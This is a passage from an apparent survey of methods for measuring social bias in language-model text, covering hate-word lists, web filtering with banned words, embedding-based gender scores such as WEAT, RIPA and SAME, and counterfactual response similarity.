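GPT-4.1 found more of the reference words, but it also proposed many more words overall. About 12% of its female words were on the reference list, compared with 15% of Llama's.

The ranking step left 324 pairs, and the human check removed 182 of them, or 56%. One pair removed was "manager" and "manageress", because the first can refer to anyone and the second is archaic. The same check removed 23% of the reference list, so human authors make these mistakes too, though apparently less often. One member of the research team did all the checking, so someone else might have removed different words.

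The lists for religion and age needed even more pruning. Of the 100 candidate words for each group, 53 remained for Christianity, 19 for middle age and 18 for Buddhism. The model's candidates included "European" for Christians and "respected" for old people, so an unchecked list used to measure stereotypes would already contain some.

Once the gender lists contained about 30 words, adding more changed the score by less than 0.00001, because a few very common words, such as "he" and "she", make up most of the count. Rarer words matter more when the aim is to find every sentence about a group.

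Lists from language models can also be unstable. Franzese and colleagues had two of Google's Gemini 3 models judge 522 words, once in the role of an early twentieth-century linguist and once as a modern one, to find words that would be judged hateful in only one role. In ten repetitions, two runs of the same model shared only about 20% of the words selected, and runs of different models shared about 5%. The task was unusually hard because an error in either role changes the outcome, and a request for ordinary insults would probably give steadier results. Still, a list from a single run may depend heavily on chance, so there is good reason to merge many runs, as Görge and colleagues did.

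### Listed words in harmless sentences

False hits distort the difference between two groups' measured rates only when they are more common for one group than for the other. Suppose 2% of the responses about one group and 1% of those about another are hostile, and a list wrongly flags a further 3% of each group's responses. The measured rates are 5% and 4%, so the difference is still one percentage point, although the ratio has dropped from 2 to 1.25.

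**Negation.** A plain count scores "Women are not weak" the same as "Women are weak" because both contain "weak" near "women". VADER's three-word negation rule would catch this "not", but it would miss the negation in "Nobody who has worked with these women would call them weak."

The closest measurements come from counterspeech, which is replies to hateful or false claims. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) examined 1,826 pairs of claims and replies. The longest run of words that a reply shared with its claim averaged 3.44 words. People who deny a claim tend to repeat its words, so a word list will often flag both the claim and the reply.

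**Quoting and condemning.** One of the replies in that collection begins "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes". If "greedy" is on the list, this sentence counts as much as the slander it rejects. Even learned classifiers make this mistake. Gligorić and colleagues found that Perspective's toxicity score wrongly marked 20% of replies to hate as hateful, and GPT-4, a leading model at the time, wrongly marked 9%. The samples were small, so the margins of error were about eight and five points. The problem is probably worse for chatbot text than for social media posts, because safety-trained chatbots often explain why a prejudice is wrong.

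Word lists can misread words that have both neutral and derogatory senses. "Snowflake" is a modern political insult, but it is literal in "A snowflake melted on her glove." The final lexicon in *HALTT* has 19 such words, including "snowflake", "tart" and "pansy", with a total of 73 neutral senses and 44 derogatory ones. In Greek, the word for "sister" can also mean a nun or be used as a slur against gay men.

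Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran two word lists over web pages from August 2024. One was a refined version of Hatebase. Its five most frequent matches included "slave" and "married to", so it would flag "She was married to a doctor" as hate speech. A frequent match from the other list was "dick", which is also a man's name.

**Words about someone else.** In "The Arab doctor treated victims of a brutal attack", "brutal" describes the attack, but a count of negative words near "Arab" includes it. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) reports this kind of count for C4, a huge collection of web text that Google used to train language models. Of the positive and negative words in the same paragraph as "Jewish", 73.2% were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab".

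The gap was smaller in *New York Times* articles and absent in Al Jazeera's, so it depends heavily on the source. It may reflect prejudice in how people write about Arabs, but the count cannot distinguish this from the effect of reports on wars in Arab countries, which would also produce a gap even if they were entirely sympathetic to the people living there.

**Reclaimed words and dialect.** Members of a group sometimes adopt an insult as a friendly or proud term, as in "We queers look after each other." Swearing can be friendly too. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) includes a Chinese comment, labeled not hateful, that swears while praising a gamer as a "maniac".

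*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested AutoMod, the moderation tool of the streaming site Twitch, on harmless sentences that GPT-4o wrote around 20 sensitive phrases. Some sentences were educational and others empowering. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest, although Twitch's rules allow empowering uses. AutoMod uses machine learning and is not simply a word list, but it behaved much like one in this test.

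### Filtering the web with a list of banned words

The best-known evidence on dialect also comes from C4. To clean the collection, its makers discarded every page that contained any word from a public list of "Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally made to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version that had gone through every filter except this one.

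The list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8%, but those pages contained 21% of the text. They averaged roughly 1,400 words and punctuation marks, compared with about 430 for the pages that were kept. As with HONEST, a longer text has more chances to contain a listed word.

Many of the discarded pages were not obscene. The researchers sorted a sample of 100,000 into 50 clusters by topic, and only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Of all the identity terms they checked, pages that mentioned sexual orientations were the most likely to be removed. In a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", they judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Most of these pages were therefore the kind the filter was meant to remove, but a large minority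 were on subjects such as same-sex marriage.

They also used software to estimate which variety of English each page was written in:

| Variety | Pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The software had learned these varieties from American tweets, so its labels for web pages are rough, but labeling errors alone are unlikely to explain a nearly sevenfold difference between the first and third rows. African American English would have been rare in C4 even without the banned-word filter, at about 0.11% of pages instead of 0.07%.

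Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the same list to their 2024 web pages, this time discarding single sentences. They tracked mentions of people listed in a public database, grouped by gender and by Western or post-colonial origin. The list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men, compared with 3.0% and 1.6% for women and men of post-colonial origin. Women lost a larger share of mentions than men in both groups, but Western people lost a larger share than people of post-colonial origin, so disadvantaged groups did not always lose more. Across all the word lists and toxicity classifiers they tried, the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions were removed was pornographic actor, which may account for some of the gender gap.

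These studies concern training data, but a word list makes the same errors when it scores a chatbot's answers. It would flag a frank answer about sexual health as offensive, and it could score a friendly reply in African American English as more hostile than the same reply in standard English.

### Bias without any listed words

Word lists also miss a great deal, including stereotypes expressed as compliments. Lin and Li reproduce a story about Li Hua, a "determined and passionate" Asian woman who studies hard, earns a computer science degree and joins a prestigious technology firm. In the companion story, a white man sets off to explore the world. A list of insults would not flag either story.

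A list of stereotypes does not necessarily solve this. In *Marked Personas* (2023), Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky also tried a lexicon of known stereotypes about Black and white people. The models' descriptions never used 11 of its words, including "lazy", "violent" and "uneducated". They used positive words from the lexicon, such as "tall" and "athletic", for both groups. GPT-3.5 used the listed words at a higher rate when describing white people, so someone relying on the lexicon could have concluded that the descriptions showed little bias against Black people.

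Later models show the same pattern. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that "resilience" and "strength" still distinguished the self-descriptions models wrote as Black people, while "heritage" and "culture" distinguished those they wrote as people who were not white. Such words were less common when the prompt gave a name instead of stating the group, or when it took the form of an interview. Rewording the prompt might therefore lower the bias measured by a list that included these words, even if the model stayed the same.

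Clearly hostile comments can also use coded language. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* gives an example that alludes to slavery but contains no slur: "As expected from a cotton picker, those movements are indeed proficient." In the Twitch audit, Shukla and colleagues sent AutoMod hateful messages from four collections. Even at its strictest setting, AutoMod caught only 22% of the messages overall, and 6% to 7% of those in the two collections of implicit hate.

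To find out why, they took 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had let through, none of which contained a slur, and replaced the name of each group with a slur for it. AutoMod then blocked all 110. Nothing else in the messages had changed, so the slurs must have made the difference.

Toxicity classifiers can show the same tendency. In *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025), a post about a "zionist occupied government", an antisemitic conspiracy theory, scored 0.30 for toxicity, while an anti-Muslim post with a slur scored 0.90. These are single examples, though, and the second post is more openly hateful in other ways.

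In *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) tested lists of derogatory terms that they had built from Wiktionary in English, French and Greek. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 decided whether each match was derogatory in context. Three people judged each of 1,600 tweets, and the majority view was the standard. In English, 94% of the tweets that this method flagged were hateful, but it found only 29% of the hateful tweets. The list had 3,904 entries, yet most hateful tweets either contained no listed term or used one in a way that Claude did not recognise as derogatory.

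### Other languages and countries

Word lists are much shorter outside English, and many smaller languages have no good list. Liartis and colleagues collected 11,310 English candidates from Wiktionary but only 965 Greek ones, and their finished Greek list has 288 entries. Surprisingly, the Greek list matched 30% of the hateful Greek tweets, about the same share as in English. Perhaps a few common slurs account for most matches in any language. But the comparison is weak because the tweets came from different collections.

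Even an English list can miss words used in much of the English-speaking world. To stay in *HALTT*, a word had to occur at least four times in a collection of American newspapers from 1770 to 1964, and at least four times in modern online posts. An insult used only in Nigeria or India would probably fail the newspaper test, so a model could repeat it without affecting the model's score.

### Ways to limit the errors

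Defenders of word lists accept most of these problems but argue that a list need not work alone. One remedy is to check the context of each match. VADER does this with fixed rules, and Liartis and colleagues did it with a language model, which received the tweet and a description of all the term's meanings. They also asked the model to look for hate speech without any list, and then combined the two methods by flagging a tweet if either did. These are the results for Claude:

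| Language | Hateful tweets found, model alone | With the list | Flags that were correct, model alone | With the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 76% | 89% | 93% | 92% |
| French | 86% | 91% | 96% | 96% |
| Greek | 87% | 92% | 76% | 75% |

With the list added, the model found more hateful tweets in all three languages and raised almost no extra false alarms. For a smaller open model, the list helped a lot in French but brought no overall improvement in English. The list is therefore a useful supplement, at least for some models. However, the result is no longer a simple count. A different version of the model might score the same text differently, and the reasons for a decision are harder to check than a match on a list.

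Another remedy is to write a list for the texts being studied. Görge and colleagues recommend ranking candidate words by how often they appear in those texts, so that the list reflects their vocabulary. This worked for gender but not for religion. Vague words such as "community" ranked highest for Christianity, so the researchers went back to the order in which the model had produced the words. A specialised list also needs regular updates, particularly if it covers groups that invent new code words to avoid detection.

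Finally, a list can serve as a first filter, with people reading whatever it flags. They can easily discard false hits, since they will see at once that "married to" is harmless, but they can't catch what the list misses. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 responses are hateful and that a list performs as well as the English one did with Claude's check. It would flag about 31 responses, 29 of them hateful, and the readers would never see the other 71 hateful ones.

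Lists of group names are better than lists of insults for selecting text to check for stereotypes, since a text about a group usually names it. Görge and colleagues use theirs to select sentences for a language model to examine. They concede that the list would miss the second sentence of "She is a woman. They are known to be bad drivers", which contains the stereotype but no listed word. Researchers could estimate how much their list misses by also reading a random sample of the unflagged responses.

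## Scores that use the meaning of single words

A word list covers only the words its makers included. An embedding covers far more of the vocabulary, because software gives a position to almost every word in the training text. Researchers can therefore rate words such as "nurse" or "sturdy" for gender without listing them in advance. They still have to choose an embedding and a set of seed words, and both choices affect the score.

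### A direction for gender

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, introduced the usual way of rating words for gender. They used an embedding that Google had trained on news articles, with 300 numbers for each word. Subtracting the embedding of "he" from that of "she" gives an arrow that points from one to the other. Whatever the two pronouns have in common cancels out, so the arrow mostly represents gender. A word's rating is its cosine similarity to this arrow:

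b(w) = cos(w, she − he)

A word leans female if its value is positive and male if it is negative. In the toy embeddings from the first section, "she" is (3, 4) and "he" is (4, 3), so the arrow is (−1, 1) and its length is √2. The value for "leader", at (2, 0), is (2×(−1) + 0×1) / (2×√2) = −0.71. The same calculation gives 0.71 for "warm", at (0, 2), and 0 for a word at (1, 1).

A single pair of seed words can mislead because words have other uses. "Man", for example, is also a verb and an exclamation. Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs, including "she" and "he", "mother" and "father", and "Mary" and "John", and calculated the direction that best accounts for all ten differences. Real ratings are much smaller than those in the toy example. Across 327 occupations, the average distance from zero was 0.08.

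The occupations at the female end were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those at the male end were maestro, skipper and protege. The researchers also asked ten American crowd workers whether each occupation was stereotypically male or female, and their answers correlated moderately with the embedding's ratings (0.51). A second embedding, trained on web pages, ordered the occupations similarly (a correlation of 0.81), so the pattern was not unique to Google's news articles.

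These ratings can avoid the "male nurse" problem that affects word counts. "Male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", but the embedding put "nurse" closer to "female" than to "male" because a word's position depends on all the contexts in which people use it.

### Gender scores for a whole text

Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *BOLD*, turned these word ratings into scores for generated text. They had language models continue openings from Wikipedia such as "A flight nurse is a registered", and checked whether the results were about men or women. They combined the ratings in two ways:

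Gender-Wavg = Σ sgn(b) × b² / Σ |b|

Gender-Max = the value of b that is furthest from zero

The first score is the weighted average that the researchers also used for emotions, so nearly neutral words have little effect on it. A text counts as female if its score is at least 0.25, male if it is −0.25 or less, and neutral otherwise. They chose these cut-offs by trying the scores on a few texts whose gender they knew.

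Suppose that the words in a short text have ratings of 0.6, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.05.

| Score | Calculation | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.65 / 4 | 0.16 | Neutral |
| Gender-Wavg | 0.3625 / 0.85 | 0.43 | Female |
| Gender-Max | largest value | 0.60 | Female |

The two scores can also disagree. If one word has a rating of 0.3 and five others have ratings of −0.1, Gender-Max is 0.3 (female) but Gender-Wavg is only 0.05 (neutral). Gender-Max depends on a single word, so a long response is more likely to get a gender label than a short one. In a sentence like "She thanked him", its label depends on which pronoun has the slightly larger rating.

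Across all models and professions, only 6.57% of the texts counted as male or female. The table shows how many did for two groups of professions, in GPT-2's text and in the original Wikipedia sentences.

| Professions | Source | Gender-Max (male, female) | Gender-Wavg (male, female) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | GPT-2 | 146, 19 | 133, 19 |
| Science and technology | Wikipedia | 66, 10 | 64, 5 |
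| Healthcare and medicine | GPT-2 | 43, 68 | 31, 63 |
| Healthcare and medicine | Wikipedia | 11, 31 | 6, 28 |

By both scores, most science texts were male and most healthcare texts were female. In science, GPT-2 was more skewed than Wikipedia by Gender-Max, with 7.7 male texts for every female one compared with 6.6. By Gender-Wavg it was less skewed, with 7.0 compared with 12.8. The scores differ because Wikipedia had so few female science texts that reclassifying five of them nearly doubled its ratio.

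### Associations the embedding brings with it

Any score of this kind risks being circular. If a chatbot writes "The nurse checked the chart", the sentence doesn't mention anyone's gender, but it could still get a female score because "nurse" leans female in Google's embedding. That score would reflect how journalists wrote about nurses years ago, and it would be the same for every chatbot that wrote the sentence. A researcher testing whether the chatbot associates nurses with women would partly be measuring the embedding's associations.

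Dhamala and colleagues tried to avoid this by using a "hard-debiased" version of the embedding, which Bolukbasi and colleagues had made as follows:

1. List the words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen" and "brother". The researchers found 218 with the help of dictionary definitions, and a classifier extended the list to 6,449 of the embedding's three million entries.
2. Remove the gender component from every other word, so that its rating becomes zero.
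3. Adjust pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that each neutral word is equally close to both.

In the toy example, the second step moves "leader" from (2, 0) to (1, 1), exactly between "he" and "she", and "warm" ends up at the same point. In a real embedding, the other dimensions would keep "leader" and "warm" apart.

After this treatment, "nurse" no longer affects the score, but neither should "warm", "brilliant", "decisive" or any other word outside the list of 6,449. Dhamala and colleagues wanted their scores to pick up words that are only indirectly related to gender, but the debiasing removes most of that information. In effect, the scores come from a long list of explicitly gendered words, each with a number. Because of the pronouns, they would label the sentence about the female colleague female and the one about the male colleague male, even if the adjectives were swapped.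 The scores are therefore suitable for finding out whom a text is about, but not how it describes them.

The list also contains mistakes. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, point out that it includes "wolf_cub" and "Au_Lait" but not "godfather". The word "godfather" might therefore add nothing to a story's male score.

A rating of zero doesn't prove that a word has lost its gender associations. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 500 most female-leaning and 500 most male-leaning words whose definitions don't specify a gender. An algorithm sorted the debiased embeddings of these words into two groups without using gender labels. The groups matched the words' original leanings with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. In a second test, a classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original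 leanings of 4,000 others with 88.88% accuracy.

This happens because debiasing moves "nurse" away from "she" but leaves it next to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Some of the grouping may just reflect subject matter, since many of the male-leaning words, such as "rookie" and "teammates", come from sport. Even so, a text could consist largely of words that readers associate with women, and each of those words could still have a rating of zero.

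### Embeddings trained on a model's own text

Training a new embedding on the text under study also keeps out associations from other text. If a chatbot usually writes about nurses as women, "nurse" will end up closer to words for women than to words for men in an embedding trained on its responses. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, recommend such embeddings for small collections because a ready-made language model may bring in outside information. However, the method needs a lot of text and can only describe a whole collection, not a single response.

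Smith, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs*, applied the method to 12 models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3. All of them are now old. The procedure was:

1. Give each model 5,015 prompts and collect 50 responses to each, for a total of 250,750 texts per model.
2. Train a separate embedding, with 50 numbers per word, on each model's texts. Do the same for 25,000 texts by people.
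3. Build a gender direction by averaging ten differences, such as "he" minus "she" and "father" minus "mother". Build a race direction from ten others, such as "white" minus "black" and "european" minus "african".
4. Compute b for 50 words that ought to be neutral, such as "leader", "manager" and "nurse". In this case, positive values mean male or white.
5. Average the absolute values of b. The result is called DirectBias, and lower is better.

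All the models had similar DirectBias scores for gender. For race, the human texts, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored highest. The researchers also averaged the signed values of b. By this measure, the human texts leaned white and male, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 leaned white and female. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google, were close to zero on both race and gender, and Smith and colleagues call them the most balanced.

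That conclusion is doubtful because opposite stereotypes cancel out in a signed average. If "nurse" is rated −0.3 and "engineer" 0.3, the signed average is 0 and DirectBias is 0.3. A model could therefore stereotype every occupation and still look balanced. The texts from Gemini 1.5 Pro did associate "nurse" with Black women.

Smith and colleagues also interpret the female lean of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as a tendency towards feminist viewpoints. This doesn't follow, since the models could show the same lean if they used women as characters in many of their examples, or often wrote about female nurses and secretaries.

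The comparison with human writing is also weak, because people had answered only 15 of the prompts and their texts covered far fewer topics. Comparisons between the models are fairer, because all of them answered the same prompts. But the embeddings included words that occurred only once, whose positions are mostly noise. Retraining the embeddings on resampled texts, as Antoniak and Mimno did 20 times for each of their collections, would help show which differences between models are real.

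Even an embedding trained on the right text can distort it. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia with a measure called the relational inner product association (RIPA). RIPA is the signed length of a word vector's projection onto the gender direction, with negative values indicating a female association. Unlike cosine similarity, it is not divided by the length of the word vector. If an embedding reproduced its training text perfectly, RIPA for the pair "he" and "she" would be proportional to the same kind of log ratio as Bordia and Bowman's co-occurrence score, so the researchers could compare the embedding directly with the counts behind it.

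| Word | Expected from the text | In the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| housekeeper | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| architect | −0.063 | 0.162 |

In the embedding, "nurse" was more than five times as female as the counts implied, and "architect" switched from one gender to the other. The average size of the association rose from 0.253 to 0.450 over 68 gender-stereotyped words, but hardly changed over 200 randomly chosen neutral words (0.125 and 0.119). This happens because words that share contexts can be close in an embedding even if they rarely occur together. "Nurse" moves towards "she" partly because it shares contexts with other female-leaning words. These indirect links may be worth finding, but a high DirectBias score could exaggerate how often the model itself connected an occupation with one gender.

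### The Word Embedding Association Test

DirectBias measures any association with gender, whereas the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) tests for a specific stereotype, such as that mathematics is for men and the arts are for women. Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan published WEAT in 2017 and modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to study associations that people may not report. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) still describes WEAT as arguably the most popular benchmark for bias in word embeddings.

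The test needs two sets of target words, X and Y, such as mathematical and artistic words, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as male and female words. The association of a single target word w is its average similarity to A minus its average similarity to B:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The test statistic adds this up over both target sets:

s(X, Y, A, B) = Σ s(x, A, B) − Σ s(y, A, B)

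Most papers report an effect size instead:

effect size = [mean of s(x, A, B) − mean of s(y, A, B)] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all the target words

Suppose that "algebra" has an association of 0.10, "geometry" 0.06, "poetry" −0.04 and "dance" −0.08. The test statistic is 0.16 − (−0.12) = 0.28. The means of the two pairs are 0.08 and −0.06, and the standard deviation of all four values is 0.073, so the effect size is 0.14 / 0.073 = 1.92, out of a maximum of 2.

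A large effect size could be an accident of how the words are spread out in the embedding, as *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) explains. The permutation test checks for this. It divides the target words into two equal sets in every possible way and computes the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of these divisions that beat the original:

p = Pr[ s(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, A, B) > s(X, Y, A, B) ]

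Four words can form only six such divisions. None scores above 0.28, so p = 0, but this is weak evidence because the original division would score highest one time in six by chance. With eight words in each set there are 12,870 divisions, so a very low p-value is much stronger evidence.

Gonen and Goldberg retested the hard-debiased embedding with sets of eight words, comparing female names such as Amy and Lisa with male names such as John and Paul. The names were still associated with family and career words (p = 0), with arts and mathematics words (p = 0.00016), and less clearly with arts and science words (p = 0.0467). Removing the gender direction had therefore not removed the stereotypes.

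*Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) points out that WEAT can confirm the stereotype it tests for but can't prove that a model is unbiased. A model that doesn't associate mathematics with men might still associate leadership with them.

WEAT also measures an embedding, which is not necessarily the same as measuring generated text. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024), for example, fed single words to BERT, ran WEAT on the internal representations at each layer, and averaged the effect sizes. This measured BERT's internal associations without having it generate any text. According to *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), WEAT was originally meant to show that embeddings reproduce known human associations, and researchers later repurposed it to predict bias "via a somewhat muddy logical journey".

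### How WEAT can overstate bias

The effect size measures how cleanly two sets of words separate, not how far apart they are, so two models with the same effect size can have very different amounts of bias. If all four associations in the example above were ten times smaller, the effect size would still be 1.92.

Ethayarajh and colleagues show how extreme this can become when each set contains only one word. The effect size is then always 2 or −2, whatever the words are. They compared "door" with "curtain":

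| Attribute words | Test statistic | Effect size | p | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| masculine, feminine | 0.021 | 2.0 | 0.0 | "Door" is more male |
| girlish, boyish | −0.042 | −2.0 | 0.5 | Inconclusive |
| woman, man | 0.071 | 2.0 | 0.0 | "Door" is more female |

The p-values are less decisive than they look because two words can be divided in only two ways, so p can only be 0 or 0.5. Real tests use more words, which makes such absurd results less likely but doesn't solve the problem of scale.

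The formula for the standard deviation also varies. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) uses the sample version, which divides by one less than the number of words. This would reduce the effect size for the four words above from 1.92 to 1.67, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

Differences in word frequency cause another error. The length of a word's embedding depends on how common the word is, and cosine similarity divides by that length. Suppose a neutral word's embedding has length 1 and an inner product of 2 with both "he" and "she", which means the training text links the word equally to both. If the embedding of "he" has length 5 and that of "she" has length 4, the cosine similarities are 0.4 and 0.5, and the word seems to lean female. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, when each attribute set contains one word, an unbiased word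 gets a WEAT association of zero only if the two attribute words are equally frequent.

They add that this usually goes unnoticed for gender, because pairs like "man" and "woman" are about equally common in most collections. It could matter more for an embedding trained on a chatbot's output. If the chatbot wrote mostly about men, that imbalance might appear in the WEAT score as an association between gender and other words.

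Ethayarajh and colleagues propose RIPA as a replacement, since it doesn't divide by the length of each seed word's vector. It has no significance test, and they argue that an embedding alone can't support one, because the reliability of an association depends on how often the words occurred together in the training text.

### The choice of seed words

Every score in this section depends on seed words, which researchers often copy from earlier papers. Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 sets of seed words from 18 highly cited works, and seven of those works had reused seeds from other research. Some sets have obvious faults. One for unpleasantness contains "cancer" and "poverty", which may be more common in texts about some groups for reasons unrelated to the writer's attitude. A set for domestic work contains "mom", so it will almost inevitably seem female. Two lists of surnames, one meant to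 represent Black Americans and the other white Americans, both include Harris and Robinson.

Antoniak and Mimno tested how much the choice of seed words matters by imagining a scholar who wants to know whether reviews of romance novels or of history books portray women more negatively. They trained embeddings on Goodreads reviews and measured how close female words were to unpleasant ones, using six sets of female words from earlier papers. The results for romance were similar across the six sets, but those for history and biography varied widely, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on which set they chose.

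A direction can also pick up something other than what its seeds represent. Antoniak and Mimno trained embeddings on *New York Times* articles from April to June 2016 and built a gender direction from Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten word pairs. The female end included "herself", "she" and "pregnant", while the male end included "his" and "himself" but also "baseball", "pitching" and "syndergaard", the surname of a New York Mets pitcher. A word like "stadium" might seem masculine in this embedding only because the articles were published during baseball season.

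How the seeds are paired also matters. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the ten gender pairs, so that "she" might be matched with "father", the direction no longer clearly separated male from female words, as one would expect if the original pairs captured gender. For pairs about social class, such as "richest" and "poorest", the shuffled version accounted for more of the variation than the original, which suggests the original pairs had not identified a clear class direction.

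van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rewrote the experiments from scratch and reproduced most of the results, including the large differences between sets of female words. The finding that seed sets with similar meanings produce a less distinct direction held in text from Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, but not in the Goodreads reviews.

Gender is probably the easiest case in English, because many common gendered words come in obvious pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that replacing "man" and "woman" with "king" and "queen" would barely change RIPA, as long as the two pairs differ in roughly the same way. Race has no such obvious pairs. Five of the ten pairs that Smith and colleagues used for race contain "white", which also describes paint, bread and wine, so their results for race are less trustworthy than those for gender. A sensible precaution is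 to repeat the measurement with several sets of seed words and report the range.

### SAME, a proposed repair

Schröder, Schulz and Hammer (2024), in *The SAME Score*, wanted a bias score whose minimum and maximum don't depend on the seed words, so that researchers can compare different models. They also wanted it to be zero only if every word is equally associated with each group. WEAT's effect size fails the second requirement because words with opposite leanings can cancel each other out.

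For two groups, SAME divides a word's WEAT association by the distance between the groups:

SAME(w) = s(w, A, B) / |â − b̂|

Here â and b̂ are the averages of each group's seed embeddings, after scaling every seed to length 1. In the toy example, with "she" as A and "he" as B, the association of "leader" is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The embeddings of "she" and "he" are so close together that no word could score beyond 0.28 in either direction. Dividing by 0.28 gives −0.71, the same as the projection at the start of this section. The score for a set of words is the average of the absolute values, which lies between 0 and 1. For more than two groups, the method combines several directions.

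The DirectBias score that Smith and colleagues used is almost the same as this, because it also averages the differences between seeds. The main weaknesses of their results are therefore the seeds and the noise, not the formula.

Schröder and colleagues tested whether the scores could predict which of two language models would behave in a more biased way. They used three collections: biographies (BIOS), online comments (Jigsaw) and pairs of stereotyped and altered sentences (CrowS-Pairs). They measured biased behaviour on the first two by how unequally a classifier built on the model's embeddings treated the groups, and on the third by how often the model rated the stereotyped sentence as more likely. The table gives the share of correct predictions; guessing would score 0.5. For more than two groups, the WEAT column shows a generalised version of the test.

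| Collection and type of bias | SAME | WEAT | DirectBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS, gender | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Jigsaw, race | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Jigsaw, religion | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Jigsaw, gender | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| CrowS-Pairs, age | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

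SAME was best or tied for best in six of the eight tests, but in most of those on BIOS and Jigsaw it was only slightly better than guessing. In two of the CrowS-Pairs tests it was usually wrong, possibly because the average ignores signs and so can't distinguish a stereotype from its opposite, while CrowS-Pairs counts only the stereotype. The extreme values in the last rows also suggest that those tests involved very few pairs of models.

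SAME was more stable than the other scores. When the researchers replaced bare job titles with whole biographies, it changed by 0.045 on average, compared with about 0.11 for both WEAT and DirectBias. But a better formula can't remove the associations that an embedding learned from its training text. If a ready-made embedding places "leader" closer to male words than to female ones, SAME will rate the word as equally male whether the text is about a woman who leads or a man.

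## Scores that compare the meaning of whole responses

Ratings of single words can't show what a response advises someone to do. "Apply for the manager's job" and "Ask the manager about a job" use nearly the same words, but the first is much bolder advice. To compare content, researchers therefore measure how close two whole responses are in meaning. If a model answers a question in much the same way for men and women, it is probably treating them alike. It is hard to decide how much difference is normal and whether a given difference is unfair.

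### Comparing the answers to paired prompts

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *LangFair*, present a free software package that they maintain at CVS Health, an American health company. One of its measures is counterfactual cosine similarity:

1. Take prompts that mention a group and swap the group words, so that "What did he do next?" becomes "What did she do next?"
2. Collect the model's responses to both versions.
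3. Convert each response into a single embedding.
4. Compute the cosine similarity of the two responses in each pair, and average the results over all N pairs.

score = (1/N) × Σ cos(response A, response B)

If four pairs have similarities of 0.95, 0.93, 0.94 and 0.50, the score is their average, 0.83. This doesn't show that the responses in three pairs are nearly identical and those in the fourth are very different. According to CVS Health's documentation, the software can also list the value for every pair, which would let a researcher find the fourth.

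LangFair also includes two measures of shared wording, BLEU and ROUGE-L. BLEU counts short runs of words that both responses contain. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both, and compares its length with the lengths of the responses. "Then he drove his car to work" and "then she drove her car to work" share five of their seven words in order, so ROUGE-L is 5/7 = 0.71. LangFair masks the gendered words before scoring, which raises the score to 1. CVS Health's *Semi-Automated Assessment with AutoEval* mentions masking only for BLEU and ROUGE-L, so differing pronouns may slightly lower the cosine similarity.

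Bouchard (2024) introduced the cosine measure in *Bring Your Own Prompts* and later tested it on five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one task, the models summarised conversations. In another, they completed openings such as "The man should work as" and "The woman should work as". The table gives the range across the five models.

| Measure | Summaries | Open-ended completions |
|---|---|---|
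| Toxic responses | 0% to 0.2% | 0% |
| Gap in sentiment | 0.001 to 0.010 | 0.000 to 0.016 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.59 to 0.64 | 0.20 to 0.29 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.89 to 0.91 | 0.51 to 0.57 |

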